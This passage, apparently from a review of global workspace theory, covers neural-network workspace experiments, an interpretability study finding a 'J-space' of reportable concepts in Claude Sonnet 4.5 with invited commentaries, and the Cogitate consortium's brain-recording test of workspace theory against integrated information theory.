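Devillers and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 small images, each showing an egg shape, a triangle or a diamond. The shapes varied in size, position, rotation and colour. Each image came with an exact list of these attributes and an English sentence generated from that list. The researchers varied how many matched pairs the network could use.

With attribute lists, a network trained with cycle losses on 5,000 matched pairs translated about as well as one trained without cycle losses on 30,000. With sentences, cycle losses cut the number of pairs needed by a factor of 4.5. In a second set of images, of a table in a simulated factory, they cut it by a factor of about seven for attribute lists and four for sentences. The researchers ran each condition only once, so these ratios are rough, but cycle losses reduced the number of pairs needed in both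 sets.

Cycle losses, however, did little to make the two modules share a code. The network needed the alignment loss for that or, less effectively, the combination of translation and demi-cycle losses. Alignment mattered in an odd-one-out task, in which two of three items share an attribute and the third differs from both in every respect. The researchers trained a classifier on the workspace vectors of images, then tested it on those of descriptions. The classifier carried over well when the workspace was aligned. Without alignment, its accuracy dropped considerably but stayed above the one in three expected by chance.

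### Using one sense in place of another

A shared code should also let a system apply what it learns through one sense to input from another. Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*. In one task, the system had to move a shape to the centre of an image and turn it to point upwards, and in the other, a simulated robot had to find its way to a table. The system learned each task by trial and error from either images or attribute lists, then had to perform it with the other kind of input without further training.

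With all four losses, transfer was nearly perfect in both tasks, even when the workspace was trained on only a quarter of the matched pairs for the robot task and a hundredth for the shape task. Workspaces trained for alignment alone, as CLIP is, or without cycle losses did not transfer well in any setting. A rival design that aligned two autoencoders transferred well only in the shape task, and only with plentiful pairs.

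Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, added a *world model*, a network that predicts the next workspace vector after a given action. The system could then practise the shape task by simulating it within the workspace. It reached a good standard after about 20,000 real steps. Dreamer, a standard method that also practises in simulation, needed about 200,000, though its final performance was slightly better. These counts exclude the workspace's earlier training on randomly chosen scenes.

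When the researchers removed either the images or the attribute lists, the systems with a workspace still performed well and the others collapsed. The researchers had told the workspace which sense to rely on, though, by setting the weights in this formula by hand:

*z* = tanh(*α*ᵥ*e*ᵥ(*x*) + *α*ₜ*e*ₜ(*y*)), where *α*ᵥ + *α*ₜ = 1

Here *z* is the workspace vector, *x* and *y* are the latent vectors of the image and the attribute list, and the function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1.

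A network can learn to set these weights itself, as Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) show in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*. They trained a workspace on clean images, sentences and attribute lists, froze it, and added a small selector based on queries and keys. They then corrupted two of the three inputs with noise and trained only the selector, which has 4,544 parameters. Two rival systems, with 92,578 and 113,340 parameters, did worse at most of the noise levels they hadn't been trained on. A selector trained on one task, such as naming the colour, helped just as much with the others. Accuracy fell by less than 5% when the only clean input was one that had always been noisy in training.

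Learned selection also helped on data without added noise. The best version scored 65.3 out of 100 when predicting a film's genres from its poster and synopsis, compared with 60.4 with random weights, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong genres.

Unlike the competition in Dehaene's simulations, where one content shuts out the rest, this kind of selection uses a weighted sum, which can blend contents and broadcast something that neither module supplied. When Maytié and colleagues gave their workspace an image and an attribute list that disagreed about an object's colour and size, and weighted them equally, the decoded image showed an object halfway between the two.

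### Chaining operations

In the networks described so far, the workspace mostly combines inputs. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, used one to add numbers by counting up. The network has a vision module, a module that adds one and an output module. It receives a digit only at the first step, together with an instruction such as "add 9". At each step, a small recurrent network called the router sets how far each module's gate to the workspace opens. To add 9 to 0, the router should open the vision gate once, the add-one gate nine times and then the output gate. Sums above 9 keep only their last digit.

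In the simpler version, the digit was a list of ten numbers with a single 1 in it, and the researchers built the modules by hand. Once the router had learned the right sequences, the network got every sum right. In the second version, the digits were handwritten images and the network also had to learn the translators and the add-one operation, and it got 90.0% of the sums right.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then left some instructions out of training and compared the network with two standard designs, an LSTM and a Transformer, neither of which had separate modules. For example, each network learned to add numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. The workspace network did significantly better in every condition except one, in which it had to add 8 after the same training. It took longer to answer when it had to add larger numbers, whereas the others seemed to go directly to a memorised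 answer. But this comparison used the hand-built version of the workspace network, which started with a perfect add-one operation that the other networks had to learn. The result therefore supports the idea that a workspace helps a system reuse operations it already has, but it is weaker evidence that a learned shared code does so.

*Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this benefit. Repeated selection and broadcast let a few modules run in any order, whereas a fixed pipeline would need a large tree of modules to cover all the sequences.

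The handwritten version is also relevant to imagination, because the network produced contents that could be pictured but that it hadn't seen in that trial. It received only an image of the 0, but when the researchers decoded the workspace into an image after each step of 0 + 9, they got the digits from 0 to 9 in order. After the 9, the router often kept the add-one module open and the images turned to nonsense. This didn't affect the score, because the router didn't send them to the output.

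### How much of an image gets through

An image can be rebuilt from the shared code only to the extent that training preserved its detail there, which the demi-cycle loss measures. Training for alignment alone does little to preserve detail, because the encoder only has to distinguish matching pairs from others. Devillers and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained a simple classifier to identify an object's shape from the workspace vector of an image. It was right 89.6% of the time when the workspace had been trained for alignment alone, 99.0% with translation added and 99.9% with all four losses. With photographs, a similar classifier sorted images into 1,000 categories with 50.3% accuracy after training for alignment alone and 55.7% after training with all four losses.

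A low demi-cycle loss doesn't guarantee a good picture, because the loss compares latent vectors, not pixels. If the vision module has already dropped the cup's handle, the workspace can return the module's vector perfectly and the decoded cup will still have no handle. Something similar happened with the factory images, where an ordinary autoencoder reproduced the unchanging background but did worse on the table, the only thing that varied. An error averaged over a whole image weights every pixel equally, even if only a few matter. Devillers and colleagues had to make the network learn the background separately and subtract it.

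The information a receiver can use also depends on its own code. The sentences in these experiments describe a shape's position as one of 49 squares, its size as one of four, and its colour with one of 141 names. A vision decoder given only the sentence can't recover the exact position. If it minimises squared error, its best output is the average of all the positions that fit the words. An image that returns to vision directly from the workspace doesn't pass through this bottleneck.

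A workspace vector of 10 or 12 numbers is not a depiction in Aleksander's sense, since no part of it has to represent the handle alone, but a module with the right decoder can rebuild a picture from it. If the brain worked this way, broadcasting a depiction would mean sending a compact code from which some receivers could make a depiction. The evidence that this can work comes from simple scenes. Devillers and colleagues did not use an autoencoder for the photographs, so their model could not rebuild images, and they tested only whether the workspace could match captions and support classification.

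These networks have no locking either, although the robot task comes closer than the others. The robot's camera shows the table from wherever the robot is, while the attribute list gives the positions of the robot and the table in the room. The vision encoder learned to extract positions from a view when it was trained to translate between images and lists, and the robot did about as well with images as with the exact list. But the encoder got the positions from the image alone, with no signal about how the robot had moved, and a view that doesn't include the table can't show where the table is.

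All these experiments test function, through performance on addition, classification and control. The decoded images are no better evidence of experience than the pictures on Aleksander's screens. VanRullen and Kanai think it is reasonable to see a global latent workspace as a way to give a machine phenomenal consciousness, but they add that this may depend on the measure of consciousness used. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, are more cautious and connect the workspace's functions with intelligence only through access consciousness.

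The designers of these networks also built in the shared space and chose losses that would make modules use it. Their results therefore can't show whether a network trained for other purposes would develop anything similar. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* examines that question for models that combine vision and language.

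## The workspace found inside a large language model

A network can develop something like a shared workspace even if nobody designs one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model from their own company, Anthropic. They found a small set of internal representations that the model can report, hold while it does something else, and use in many kinds of reasoning. A comparison with an earlier stage of training suggests that such representations form while a model is learning to predict text, before it learns to act as an assistant. But the researchers looked for representations of words, so it is much less clear whether the model shares anything as detailed as a depiction.

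### The residual stream

Claude splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix, *W*, converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next.

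The residual stream resembles Baars's blackboard, since every layer can read what earlier layers wrote. But later layers can read everything in the stream, including grammatical information that few components use. The model has a workspace in an interesting sense only if some of the contents are much more widely useful than the rest.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues started from reportability, which psychologists often use to decide whether someone was conscious of a stimulus. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

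Let *h*ₗ(*t*) be the stream at layer *l* and token *t*, and let *z*(*t*′) be the stream at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each number in *z*(*t*′) changes when one slightly changes each number in *h*ₗ(*t*). The researchers averaged these matrices:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)]

Here E is the average over a thousand prompts, over the tokens *t* in each prompt, and over every *t*′ from *t* onwards. Multiplying *W* by *J*ₗ gives one *lens vector* for each token in the vocabulary. To find out what an activation *h* contains, the researchers compute

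lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

where norm rescales the list and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-ranking tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say.

The average matters because a single prompt doesn't separate a concept from how the model is using it. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "8" by 3 and the score of "spider" by 1 in this prompt. In 999 other prompts, the same push raises "spider" by 1 and has no effect on "8". From the first prompt alone, one would label the direction "8". Across all 1,000 prompts, the average is 1 for "spider" and 0.003 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

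The small size of the push also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, discusses this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and others. A tiny push doesn't set off the further processing that a strong thought of basketball would, so the lens picks up what is in the stream now. An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer and often shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

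### The J-space

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a mixture of enough lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at once:

*h* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *aₖvₖ* + remainder, with every *a* ≥ 0

Each *v* is a lens vector, each *a* is the amount of that vector, and *k* is usually no more than 25. The *J-space* is the set of activations that such a sum can produce exactly. If the lens vectors were three arrows drawn from one point on a flat page and *k* were 1, the J-space would be the three rays along the arrows, and most of the page would lie outside it.

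To test whether a concept affects the model's behaviour, the researchers swap it for another. If an activation contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 of the "ant" vector, they change the amounts to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Reporting, holding and reasoning

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. When they swapped it for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, and they added the vector for "lightning" while it read the question. Claude reported a thought about lightning. The method worked for most of the concepts they tried.

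The J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. The researchers recorded the activation just before Claude began to talk about each of many concepts, subtracted what the concepts had in common, and split the remainder into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part accounted for 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the part outside at the same strength. The smaller effect vanished when they held the J-space part fixed.

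Claude could also hold a concept while doing something else. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared at the top of the readout. An instruction to work out 3² − 2 produced "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence. Claude's control was imperfect, however. Mentioning a concept made it appear in the readout almost as often as telling Claude to think about it, and telling Claude not to think about it barely reduced this.

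The J-space contents also affect reasoning. In the web-spinning example, "spider" appears in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When another Claude model, Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in successively later layers.

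Baars's theory also requires that many processes can use the same content. When the researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" in several prompts, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. This is good evidence of shared content, because the lens picks out the "France" vector for its tendency to make the model say "France", not for its effect on questions about capitals. But across 192 trials, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The model may do small sums elsewhere, or it may represent numbers in directions that the lens misses.

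### What the model can do without the J-space

The clearest evidence that the J-space has a special role comes from passages in Spanish that never mention which language they are in. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a question about the passage. In one example, the results were as follows:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
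| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The pattern was nearly the same in all eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every kind of task, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using it. The model must rely on some other representation of the language to keep writing in Spanish.

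In another test, the number of characters in a line entered the J-space only when a question required it. Claude can continue a passage and break the lines at a consistent width, which requires tracking each line's character count. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the count instead, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but did not change where Claude broke its lines.

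The researchers then removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Claude could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero when they removed the vectors from the widest range of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then contained the intermediate results.

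Removing concepts more selectively shows that a single concept can have different uses at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept. For example, one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France, and they asked Claude to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing habitual responses.

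Removing J-space vectors also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, though still fluent. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling. The J-space therefore seems to support a way of writing about anyone's experience, and the result is not evidence that Claude has experiences.

### Layers, capacity and thresholds

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they mostly contain the next word. The researchers aren't sure whether the early layers really lack such concepts or whether the lens fails to detect them.

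Between layers 38 and 92, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in activity beyond what random vectors would explain. These 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point across all these layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When Claude read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the first few, including ones it had not yet read. The J-space seems to have held the category *animal* rather than a memory of the list. When the list switched to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

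Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may contain something like one state of mind at a time. Tests with two simultaneous tasks only partly support this. Claude could hold citrus fruits and farm animals together with little interference, even at the same token. When one task was arithmetic, the fruit and the computed answer rarely appeared together, and the answer appeared in only 72% of trials, down from 95%.

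The two neuroscientists also looked for ignition, which in their theory makes entry to the workspace all or nothing. Their first draft prompted further analyses from Anthropic, in which Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two countries in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As they altered the blend, the activity changed gradually in early layers, but from about layer 38 it switched abruptly from one country to the other. With the most ambiguous blends, individual trials ended up near one country or the other, seldom in between.

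This resembles the split outcomes in Dehaene's experiments, but Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated. One reason is that some country always wins in this test, whereas in a typical experiment on conscious access, a weak stimulus may fail to enter the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model images at different levels of contrast, to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily.

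### Circuits that read and write the vectors

If the J-space is a means of broadcasting, many components should be able to read from it and write to it. Gurnee and colleagues found that blocks of neurons in the workspace layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions in the stream. They also compared each neuron's connections with a pool made up equally of lens vectors and the directions of neurons in neighbouring layers. The closest match was a lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the layers before the workspace and for 60–65% in the workspace layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the connections of J-space patterns and ordinary ones differ about a hundredfold in some parts of the network.

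Some attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying J-space contents from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that did this best, about 67% of the top 25 words in the readout remained in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads. Claude's reports of implanted thoughts fell from 54% of trials to 9%. But its next-word prediction changed at only 5% of tokens, so these heads matter much more for what enters the J-space than for predicting ordinary text.

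In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long find this evidence inconclusive. The lens selects vectors for their influence on later output, so one would expect them to have strong effects inside the model too, and those effects might come from many unrelated mechanisms. They accept that Claude has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a unified *stream*, with shared mechanisms that control which ones enter it and what they affect.

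A workspace as Baars described it must also connect specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules in Claude, so it is harder to say what a global broadcast would have to reach. "Global" could hardly mean every circuit, since many circuits don't use the J-space. Butlin and colleagues still think the findings justify the term "global workspace", provided readers keep these differences in mind.

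### Loops, bodies and a partial replication

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the workspace arose from training, whereas VanRullen's group engineered theirs. They also identify large differences from the brain. Information passes through Claude's layers in one direction, so no loops can sustain a state within a single pass. Successive layers can partly substitute for a loop, as in the arithmetic example, but only for as many steps as there are layers. After that, the model has to write a word and read it back, which preserves far less than the full activation. But its attention heads can retrieve representations from earlier tokens directly, so it has less need to sustain a pattern than Aleksander's or Shanahan's networks do.

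Claude also has no body in a particular place, so it lacks the muscular signals that Aleksander's locking requires. Training it as an assistant does give the J-space a point of view, but this is a tendency to evaluate and doesn't place anything to the left or right. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and feeling no more pain, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the trained assistant's readout while it was still reading the message. In the version trained only to predict text, the words at the same point included "pain" and "now".

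Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose internals anyone can inspect. Nanda writes in a commentary that swaps had a weak but positive effect on verbal reports, and that they had moderate success in getting the model to hold a concept in mind. Tests with translation and misspelt words also worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

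The result for two-step factual questions was ambiguous. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. The vectors for France and Paris might be similar, in which case swapping France would change the answer even if the model never reasoned from country to capital. There is better evidence against this explanation in Claude, where swapping the intermediate fact took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda is convinced that language models have a working memory for intermediate results but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace.

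### Labels or depictions

The lens can find only contents that have a token. If a model with a J-space looked at a picture of a red cup and a blue plate, the readout might include "red", "blue", "cup" and "plate", but it could not include the exact curve of the handle, because no token stands for it. The list also would not show which object was red. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the J-space as an unordered collection of concepts, although the model may well bind them in ways the lens does not detect.

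When Claude was given a face drawn in typed characters, the readout showed that it had recognised a face, so a label for what the characters depicted had reached the J-space. This is not evidence that the shape of the mouth or the distance between the eyes had reached it too. Even the contrast experiment that Dehaene and Naccache propose would test only when a label appears, not how much of the picture's detail reaches the J-space with it.

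The line-breaking experiment comes closer to spatial detail. Claude used the width of a line without any number in the J-space, but a number appeared there when it had to report or reason about the width. This fits Yang's proposal that access involves translating content into discrete symbols. Dehaene and Naccache see a similar parallel in J-space activity, which concentrates on a few vectors, as one would expect of a continuous system that imitates symbols.

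An experiment on imagining provides further evidence that labels can change on their own. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They did the same with the tense of a sentence, the part of speech of a word and its capitalisation. The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the readout by several standard deviations. A separate measure of the property, which excluded the J-space, stayed within about one standard deviation of normal, whereas real examples moved it by three to six. In Aleksander's networks, imagining a cup partly recreates the activity of seeing one. Claude instead seems to have changed the label and left its more detailed representation of the text as it was.

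Some of the limits come from the lens, which splits "blackmail" into fragments, for example. Gurnee and colleagues built one extension that finds whole words and another that produces short phrases, but both still describe activity in words. What the lens can show also depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and colleagues found these in the readout when the model was reading ambiguous text. They suspect that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar, which the lens cannot show because no single token expresses it.

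When Gurnee and colleagues held the J-space part of a concept fixed, the part outside the J-space had no effect on Claude's reports. But those reports were single words, and a question about the curve of a handle might draw on information that a question about sports doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is verbal because Claude acts by producing words. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual component, but they have not tested this prediction.

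Pictorial detail could also be available without entering the J-space. In a model that accepts images, the detail could stay at the tokens that represent the image, and attention heads could retrieve it when it was needed for a later token. Gurnee and colleagues swapped only contents that had names. To test whether pictorial detail undergoes something closer to a broadcast, researchers could find the direction that represents the curve of a handle, swap in a different curve, and check whether the model's descriptions, comparisons and drawings all changed to match.

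## What reaches frontal cortex when a person sees an image

Researchers can look for the curve of a cup's handle in a brain as well as in a language model, by checking which details of an image they can decode outside visual cortex. They have focused most on prefrontal cortex, because workspace theorists make their strongest claim about it. In the lecture *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, Dehaene predicts that workspace activity, including that of prefrontal neurons, should contain a "complete neural code" for anything a person is conscious of. That code would include the cup's colour, outline and position. So far, researchers have found good evidence that human prefrontal cortex encodes what kind of thing a person is looking at, but much less evidence that it encodes the details.

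### Seeing and reporting

Much of the evidence for wide spread comes from stimuli so faint that people or animals notice them only some of the time. Because the stimulus stays the same, it can't explain a difference in brain activity between seen and missed trials. *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (Dehaene, 2026) describes one such experiment, published in 2018 by van Vugt, Roelfsema, Dehaene and others. Monkeys watched for a brief stimulus of varying contrast while electrodes recorded from V1, V4 and prefrontal cortex. The monkeys reported a stimulus by moving their eyes towards it, and reported seeing nothing by looking at a separate dot. When they missed a very faint stimulus, the signal faded between V1 and V4. When they missed a stronger one, the signal reached V4 but failed to take hold in prefrontal cortex. Whenever they reported a stimulus, prefrontal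 activity ignited.

However, prefrontal activity also ignited on trials with no stimulus, when a monkey mistakenly reported one. The monkey may have had an illusory experience, or it may only have decided to report something. Even when there was a stimulus, the monkey needed to know only that it was there and where to look.

A human experiment by Levinson, He and colleagues (2021) offers better evidence that information spreads. They showed people images of animals, faces, objects and houses at such low contrast that people recognised each image about half the time. When people recognised an image, the researchers could decode its category from all the cortical regions involved, including regions that became less active. They could not decode it from regions below the cortex, although some of these became more active. A change in a region's activity therefore doesn't reliably show whether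 the region carries information about the category. But the participants also had to say which category they had seen, and some of the decoded information may have concerned their answer.

Reporting is the main difficulty with such experiments. Someone who reports an image must judge whether they saw it, remember the judgement and prepare a response. These steps all involve frontal cortex, and much of that activity may differ between seen and unseen trials. Dehaene (2026), in *La "distillation" des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, accepts that reporting adds processes that experience does not strictly need.

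Having to report an image can greatly increase frontal activity. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image and the person sees them alternately. Frässle and colleagues (2014) used eye movements and pupil size to tell which image people were seeing, so that nobody had to report it. Frontal activity at the switches was much weaker than when people did report them. Dellert and colleagues (2021) found that faces people had noticed but didn't need for their task activated prefrontal cortex only weakly, but activated a large frontal and parietal network once people had to respond to them. A workspace theorist can reply that the workspace exists to make content usable, so it should be more active when people use the content. In that case the extra activity is evidence about use, and showing that experience alone involves prefrontal cortex requires other evidence.

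### The Cogitate experiment

The largest attempt to get around this problem comes from the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of two rival theories and researchers committed to neither. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The consortium tested workspace theory against *integrated information theory* (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole. IIT's supporters expect the network that does this best to be towards the back of the cortex.

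The two sides agreed on predictions, and on what would count as failure, before seeing the results. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. The main differences between the predictions were as follows:

| | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where one can decode what the person sees | In prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | Best in posterior cortex, with no gain from adding prefrontal cortex |
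| What happens while an image stays in view | Prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Posterior cortex stays active for as long as the person sees the image |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas selective for faces or objects, briefly, with prefrontal cortex | The same areas, throughout, with V1 and V2 |

The study had 256 participants. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity well but is slow, was used on 120 of them. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates activity less well. The other 34 were people with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Recordings from these electrodes are precise in both time and location but cover only scattered sites. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), which accompanies the release of some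 of the data, confirms that each method was used on different people, so any agreement between methods is between separate groups. The researchers developed their fMRI and MEG analyses on a third of the participants and report results from the rest.

Participants saw one image at a time for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each image showed a face, an object, a letter or a meaningless letter-like shape (a "false letter"). Each category had 20 members, such as 20 different faces, which could face forwards, left or right. In some blocks, participants looked out for a particular face and a particular object, which made letters and false letters irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, they looked out for a particular letter and a particular false letter instead.

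This design has two advantages for studying content. The images were large, clear and in the centre of vision, so a weak stimulus is very unlikely to explain a failure to find some feature in prefrontal cortex. Participants also never had to respond to the way an image faced or how long it lasted, so if those features did appear in prefrontal cortex, the task would not be the reason.

### Category, identity and orientation

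To test for category, the researchers trained a classifier on trials where faces and objects were irrelevant and then applied it to trials where they mattered, or the other way round. A classifier that works on both has found something that doesn't depend on the task. For orientation, they tried to tell which way a face was pointing. The approximate accuracies were:

| Feature | Recording | Posterior areas | Prefrontal areas |
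|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object (chance is 50%) | Intracranial | Over 95% | 70% |
| | fMRI | 75% | 60% |
| Direction of a face (chance is 33%) | Intracranial | 95% | Not above chance |
| | MEG | 75% | 35% |
| | fMRI | 45% | Not above chance |

The higher intracranial and MEG figures for direction come from averaging several trials. The 35% MEG figure was above chance, but the signal may have leaked from posterior areas, because MEG records from outside the head.

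The results for object identity were similar. In the intracranial data, two showings of the same object produced more similar patterns in posterior cortex than two different objects did, and this difference lasted while the object was in view. The researchers found no information about identity in prefrontal cortex for any category. The same method also failed to detect the identity of faces in posterior cortex.

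These accuracies also give some idea of how much information the classifiers recovered. If faces and objects are equally common and errors equally likely in both directions, a classifier that is right with probability *p* gives

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per image. At 95% this is 0.71 bits, and at 70% it is only 0.12. The prefrontal recordings therefore yielded about an eighth of a bit on a question with a one-bit answer. The neurons themselves may hold much more, because a classifier can only use what the electrodes pick up.

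Adding prefrontal recordings to posterior ones did not improve the classifiers. IIT predicts this result, but it is also consistent with workspace theory, because the broadcast could simply repeat information that posterior cortex already holds.

The experiment also did not test whether locking persists in the signals that reach frontal cortex. Participants kept their eyes on a central point and every image appeared there, so they never saw an image to their left or right.

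### When the image disappears

The researchers could use activity in posterior cortex to tell faces from objects for about as long as the image lasted. With activity in prefrontal cortex, they could do so for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, whether the image lasted 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. This fits the brief ignition that workspace theory predicts when an image appears.

The theory also predicts ignition when the image disappears, because the person then becomes conscious of a blank screen. The researchers looked for electrodes that responded at both moments. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the full predicted pattern. A looser, exploratory analysis found one, which responded earlier than the theory predicts. The main analysis found ten electrodes with this pattern in visual cortex, so it could detect the pattern.

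Some of IIT's predictions also failed. Twenty-five of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was in view, as IIT predicts, but these included only 8 of the 53 face-selective ones. Information about which way a face was turned faded from posterior cortex after about half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen. The predicted sustained synchrony with V1 and V2 did not appear. The planned measure of synchrony did not support workspace theory either, but a different measure, added later, showed brief links between prefrontal cortex and the areas selective for faces and objects.

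Ferrante and colleagues do not name a winning theory, but they ask whether prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of or only part of it, such as categories and abstract concepts. This is the study's most important question for depicted content, because a category is the part of an image that a word can convey.

### How each side replied

Dehaene considers the brief prefrontal activity a success for workspace theory, especially because it occurred for images that participants could ignore. He blames the missing detail on the recordings. Prefrontal neurons with different preferences lie mixed together, whereas neurons in visual cortex that respond to similar things tend to cluster. An electrode that pools tens of thousands of cells could therefore pick up orientation in visual cortex and miss it in prefrontal cortex, even if both areas represented it. This objection is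 reasonable, so the negative results can't rule out a detailed prefrontal code. But both sides had agreed beforehand that these were the best methods available, and his objection doesn't provide evidence that the detail is there.

Dehaene suggests that the response at the end of an image was missing because participants had stopped attending by then, having no reason to care when the image disappeared. He proposes making the disappearance matter to them, for example by having the object pass behind a screen. He also doubts that participants were always conscious of which way an image faced.

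In a follow-up, Lepauvre, Engeser, Dehaene and Lucia Melloni (2026) showed the same kinds of images to people who were making decisions about sounds. The appearance of an image delayed those decisions, even if the image required no response, but its disappearance had very little effect. Dehaene points out that this fits the brief prefrontal activity. The result is good evidence that an image occupies some limited stage of processing only briefly, but someone may still see a face after it has stopped interfering with a decision about a sound.

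In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), Block notes that people who look steadily at an image say they see it the whole time. He argues that concluding they are conscious of it for only a few hundred milliseconds requires trusting the decoding over their reports, which workspace theorists have usually treated as the standard.

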